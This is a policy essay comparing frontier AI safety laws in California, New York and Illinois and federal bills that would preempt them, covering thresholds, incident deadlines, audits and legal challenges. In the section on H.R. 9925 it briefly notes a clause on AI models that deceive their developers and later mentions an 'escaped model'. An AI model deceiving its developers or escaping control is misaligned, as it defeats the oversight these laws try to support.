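States learning from each other's results cannot explain much of the spread of frontier AI laws so far. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by early June 2026, about five months after California's SB 53 took effect and before New York's RAISE Act did. California's first yearly summary of incidents was not due until January 2027, so nobody in Illinois could have known whether the rules prevented any harm. Legislators could still learn from California's politics, because Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, which suggested that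 a governor would accept a law based on disclosure.

Competition is probably weak too. A developer cannot escape the New York act by moving its headquarters to Texas, because the act applies to models the developer offers in New York. A governor might still worry about losing a data center or a research office to a friendlier state. That leaves imitation and pressure from Washington. States also coerce their own local governments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago cannot write its own rules.

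### When companies spread a rule themselves

A rule can spread without a second government adopting it. The political scientist David Vogel described the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), named after the state's strict limits on car emissions. The effect requires a market too valuable for companies to leave, and it is stronger if companies that already meet the strict rule support it elsewhere, where it will burden their competitors.

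The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European version the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She listed five conditions for it: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, a preference for strict rules, a regulated target that cannot easily move away (such as consumers), and a product that is costly to make in separate versions.

Because of the last condition, strict rules on disclosure and testing are more likely to spread this way than strict rules on who may use a model. When a developer publishes a safety framework for California, anyone online can read it. The developer will also usually test a model once and use the results everywhere. But it can easily send an incident report to one state and not another, or withhold a product from a single market. In 2024, Meta said it would not release a coming model that handled both images and text in the European Union because of the regulatory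 environment there.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, which fits Vogel's account, since California already required both companies to do most of what SB 315 requires. The EU has mostly influenced companies. Several American developers signed its Code of Practice, but no American state has adopted its compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

### Five provisions in five texts

The table compares the final, vetoed text of SB 1047 from August 2024, the three state laws as enacted, and H.R. 9925 as introduced on 23 July 2026.

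| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | H.R. 9925 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue line for large developers | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $50 million in 36 months, plus at least $1 billion in AI spending |
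| Ordinary incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment |
| New oversight body | Nine-member board | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None | Under Secretary of Commerce |

The compute threshold is the only provision that appears in all five texts, and it predates them all. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and H.R. 9925 still uses that phrase. By the time President Trump rescinded the order, the threshold had appeared in state bills.

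The revenue threshold is more recent. California adopted its $500 million figure in September 2025. Three months earlier, New York's legislature had passed its first version of the RAISE Act, with a test based on spending over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's. Illinois also used the $500 million figure, as did the federal discussion draft of 2 June 2026, but in July the federal sponsors replaced it with a test that combines revenue and spending.

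California dropped a 72-hour reporting deadline and an audit requirement from its legislation, but both reappeared in other states. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, and SB 53 extended that to 15 days. New York adopted much of California's law but kept the 72-hour limit. Illinois developers must send their 72-hour reports to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The June federal draft used California's 15 days, and the July bill switched to 72 hours. The audit requirement was removed from California's bill in September 2025, and Illinois included one the following year.

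The oversight body spread much less readily. California removed its board, New York created an office and Illinois relied on existing agencies. The federal bill includes a regulator, but it is a single official whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. One reason is that an office needs a budget, staff and a place in the state's bureaucracy, while a legislature can copy a definition for nothing. An office also gives opponents something specific to attack. New York partly solved the budget problem by charging developers for its office, and Illinois copied the charge but did not create an office.

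### Shared wording and real influence

Two legislatures can pass matching provisions without one influencing the other. California and New York, for example, could both have taken the 10^26-operation threshold from Biden's order without looking at each other's bills. Better evidence of influence is what politicians said at the time, or shared details that two legislatures would be unlikely to invent separately.

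When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she said that it "builds on California's recently adopted framework". A later amendment replaced the act's original definitions with versions of California's. Illinois Senate Republicans describe SB 315 as modelled on the California and New York laws. A legislative caucus's description of its state's law is stronger evidence of influence than a law firm's comparison, though a caucus can exaggerate in a press release how much a law borrows from others to make it look less radical.

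Advocacy groups also carry ideas from one bill to the next. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of SB 53, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, when Encode was called Encode Justice. When the same group helps with two bills, the second may resemble the first even if legislators never studied the earlier bill. According to the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the bill also drew on the report by the experts Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047.

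H.R. 9925 borrows from all three states. The bill's text, which Trahan's office published, shows these parallels:

- Its clause on models that deceive their developers nearly repeats California's, including the exception for tests designed to elicit deception. The June draft had no such clause.
- Its registration section asks for the same ownership details as New York's, down to the 5 percent line for private companies and 50 percent for public ones. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.
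- Its audit section follows Illinois's on auditors' experience, financial interests, note-taking and how long developers must keep reports.

The clearest change is in the audit section. In the June draft, one licensed body would have checked both compliance and the adequacy of a developer's safeguards. The July bill separated the two tasks and set terms for the compliance audit similar to those Illinois had just passed. Some of the wording is older. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, required auditors to examine the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance, and H.R. 9925 uses the same words.

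Shipan and Volden had found a similar upward spread of rules in *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006). Local smoking restrictions made a statewide law more likely where the state had a professional legislature or strong health advocates. Elsewhere, they could reduce the pressure for a statewide law.

Some states have considered frontier oversight bills without enacting them. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286 in 2026 to make frontier developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House told Utah legislators in February that it opposed the bill and considered it unfixable, and the legislature did not enact it. Because the bill had a Republican sponsor in a Republican state, the White House's opposition is a plausible example of coercion, though the bill might have failed without it. Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, would require safety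 plans and yearly audits. By late October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute, only California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier oversight laws.

### When a state accepts federal compliance

A state can reduce duplication without giving up its law by accepting compliance with a federal rule as compliance with its own. Lawyers sometimes call a provision that does this an equivalence clause. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California for a broad one that would treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California's SB 53 and New York's act are much narrower, letting each state designate federal standards only for incident reporting.

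These clauses can make a state's requirements stricter. New York counts a theft of model weights as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. Suppose a federal agency issued voluntary guidance that counted every theft of weights, as H.R. 9925 does. A developer that chose the federal guidance would then violate state law if it failed to report a theft that hurt nobody.

These provisions can also lower standards, because a federal rule need only be "substantially equivalent" to the state's. A 15-day deadline, like the one in the June draft, is clearly not equivalent to New York's 72 hours, because it is five times as long. But if a federal rule allowed 96 hours and covered far more incidents, New York's office would have to decide whether the broader coverage made up for the extra day. An office with few technical staff, under pressure from developers who want to file one report, might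 approve a standard that was weaker overall. New York must withdraw a designation if the federal standard falls below its own, but this helps only if the office notices.

The clauses leave the choice with each state, so they cannot guarantee developers a single rule. Preemption takes that choice away.

### The executive order of December 2025

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and gave up in early December. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

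Under the Constitution, federal statutes and the regulations they authorize can override state law, but an executive order alone cannot. The order therefore told federal agencies to use the powers they already had. The Attorney General was to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to federal broadband programme money left over after they had built their networks. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws, although Congress has never clearly given the commission authority over AI developers.

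The task force has three main arguments available against a frontier law, none of them easy to win.

One legal argument against California's SB 53 is that it unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 treats developers in California and elsewhere alike, so it resembles the law the Court upheld.

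The government could also argue that a state law conflicts with existing federal law, but that argument is hard to make while no federal statute regulates frontier models. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 does not change this, because companies' promises to a president are not federal law.

Free speech is perhaps the best argument against SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer could object that SB 53 similarly forces it to give opinions about the dangers of its own models. California would answer that a safety framework describes how a company makes its product, which is closer to a warning label. In March 2026 a federal judge rejected xAI's request to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers disclose information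 about their training data. That is a good sign for SB 53, although a safety framework contains more judgement than a description of data.

The Justice Department did join one lawsuit, xAI's challenge to Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, in April 2026. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature replaced the law the next month. The department's argument would be of little use against the three frontier laws, because they do not concern discrimination.

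The threat of losing broadband money could influence a state sooner than a lawsuit could. But Congress, not the president, sets the conditions on federal grants, and states could sue over any condition the broadband statute does not authorize. Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months after the order, so the threat did not deter every state.

### Three years of preemption, then a ceiling, then a floor

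The order also called for federal legislation to preempt state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) presents the June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan as a response to that call. The White House had asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in its own recommendations in March.

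Supporters of preemption had already proposed limits on it. H.R. 5388, a 2025 House bill reproduced by congress.wiki, endorses preemption that is precise, temporary and clear in scope. None of the three versions of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal clearly meets all three criteria.

The June draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) says this would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds to that list California's AB 2013 and part of its SB 942, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content.

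The draft was less clear than the sponsors' description because it preserved state rules on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, so California could argue that this duty survived while the duty to write a framework did not. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says only that the draft "could" preempt the three laws.

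Under the U.S. House discussion draft, the new federal duties on transparency and audits would also end after three years. If Congress did nothing, they would expire together with the bar on state rules. States could then presumably enforce their old laws again, since preemption suspends a law without repealing it. But companies might have dismantled their state compliance programmes by then, and New York's office might have lost its staff.

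Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. The sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing H.R. 9925, which Bullock later praised.

The July bill, H.R. 9925, would bar states from requiring more than federal law does on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The limit on state laws has no expiry date.

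The word "new" could mean obligations that a state creates after the bill becomes law, which would leave SB 53 in place, or any obligation that goes beyond the federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that the clause is aimed at the three existing laws, but a court would start with the text. Congress could clarify this by naming the laws or giving a cutoff date.

The bill's preemption also covers more models than its federal duties do. The duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bar on state incident reporting covers incidents involving any "AI model". If a thief stole the weights of a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, federal law would not require a report, and a state could not require one either. States might still be able to set transparency and audit rules for models below the threshold, because the clause on those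 rules refers to "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines only for frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation also warned that drafting problems could make the preemption broader than the sponsors intended.

States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in would receive incident reports and could sue for the federal penalties. If the US Attorney General then sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause. State enforcement would help where the federal government was too busy or too friendly with a company to act, but not where a state considered the federal rules too weak.

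According to Trahan's summary of 19 November, the revised bill replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption", under which states could keep or pass laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. The sponsors had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The text will need a rule for deciding which of two laws protects the public more. For example, New York's law has the same deadline as the bill but defines an incident more narrowly. A developer could follow both laws, unless the federal one displaced every state rule that was weaker in any respect.

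### One developer and a stricter state rule

Imagine a company that has $1 billion in annual revenue, has spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years and trains models using more than 10^26 operations. A state passes a law that goes further than Illinois's. The law requires an outside assessor to judge twice a year whether the company's safeguards are good enough, not just whether it followed its own framework.

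| Legal position | What happens to the state rule | What outside checks the company faces |
|---|---|---|
| No federal statute, only the December 2025 order | Binds unless a court blocks it | Two state assessments a year |
| June draft | Unenforceable for three years, if it counts as regulating development | Two federal assessments a year, after a first year with none |
| H.R. 9925, July | Barred with no end date, if the obligation counts as "new" | One federal compliance audit a year |
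| November revisions | Survives as the more protective law | Two state assessments, plus any federal audit |

The June draft would have suspended the state rule but imposed a similar federal one, requiring every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a licensed assessor. The preemption would have begun on enactment, and the assessments up to a year later. Both would have expired three years after enactment, so the company might have faced federal assessments for only two years.

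The July bill would require much less of this company. Its revenue over 36 months is $3 billion, below the $5 billion threshold for the top tier, so federal law would require only a compliance audit. The state could not impose the adequacy assessment that Congress had chosen not to require.

A federal floor would create the most work for the company, though it might not double the work. If the state accepted the federal audit as part of its own assessment, the assessor would only have to add a judgement about the safeguards.

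### One national rule or several state ones?

The first argument for a single national rule is that AI's risks cross state lines. A pathogen designed with a model's help, for example, would not stay in Illinois. Obernolte and Trahan make this argument in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, though they acknowledge the "serious work" behind the state laws. The federal government also has classified intelligence and laboratories that no state can match. And a strict law in California affects people in Ohio, who cannot vote for California's legislators.

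Complying with many laws also costs money. In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would gain the federal budget roughly $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate relies on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

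Even if the estimate were right, little of it would apply to frontier laws. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and only one of them, SB 53, was a frontier law like those compared here, because Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act. The other 130 cover many other subjects and can affect thousands of businesses, whereas the main duties in the three frontier laws fall on a handful of very large companies. The three laws also share a compute threshold, a revenue line and most of their definitions, so they are not much of a patchwork.

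Costs could grow if more states required their own audits. Suppose an assessment costs $2 million and ten states each require two a year:

10 × 2 × $2 million = $40 million

That is 4 percent of the imagined company's revenue. If all ten accepted the same two assessments, the cost would fall to $4 million. States can get most of the benefit of a national rule by accepting each other's audits if they agree on who is a competent auditor, which they have not yet done.

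The usual argument for state laws is that states can experiment and Congress can then copy what works. Illinois will test whether enough competent auditors exist, and New York will test whether developers can fund a regulator without controlling it. A federal ceiling on state rules would end these experiments before they produced results, since the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028.

But experiments work only if states try different things and publish the results. The more closely states copy California, the less they can learn from one another. Their incident reports are also confidential, and catastrophes are too rare for anyone to compare rates between states. The best case for state laws may therefore be that they exist and no comparable federal law does. A company that asks Congress to replace them with a promise of future rules is asking for a period with no such rules at either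 level.

Federal car emissions law is a compromise between a single national standard and separate rules in each state. Since 1967, it has let California seek permission to set stricter standards than the national ones. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards but not create a third set, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards. A frontier AI law could let states choose between the federal audit and one stricter alternative in the same way. But this arrangement depends on continuing federal consent, and in June 2025 Trump signed resolutions revoking permission for several of California's vehicle rules.

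Federal law should also treat different duties differently. Incident reports would suit a single national form and deadline, because engineers dealing with an escaped model should not have to compare statutes. Congress could require the federal agency to pass each report to the states at once. Audits are better suited to a federal minimum that states can exceed, since nobody yet knows how to do them well.

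### Preemption in the new Congress

The House sent H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like the other pending bills, it has until 3 January 2027 to pass.

The next House will have a Democratic majority, which improves the prospects of a federal floor that lets states require more. Trahan, a Democrat, has already moved to a floor, and the rival SAFE AI Act would also set one. The 99 to 1 vote in 2025 showed that hardly any senators would then defend a long ban on state laws with no federal rules in their place. The vote is weaker evidence of how senators would treat a ceiling combined with real duties. The Senate draft that Reuters described in September 2026 would combine the two by overriding state laws and letting the government block unsafe models.

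Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). CCIA's members may see little value in a floor that leaves every stricter state law in place. In May 2026 the group asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, but he signed it.

A bill also needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. The administration wants a national standard that replaces state rules, while Democrats have little reason to give up state laws for weak federal ones. The two sides might agree to bar states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones on incident reports but allow stricter rules on audits. Or they might agree to bar stricter state rules only once the federal regulator has rules in force and auditors at work.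 The second arrangement would answer the objection that H.R. 9925 preempts state law long before its assessments begin.

Developers cannot plan around a deal because none exists. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.
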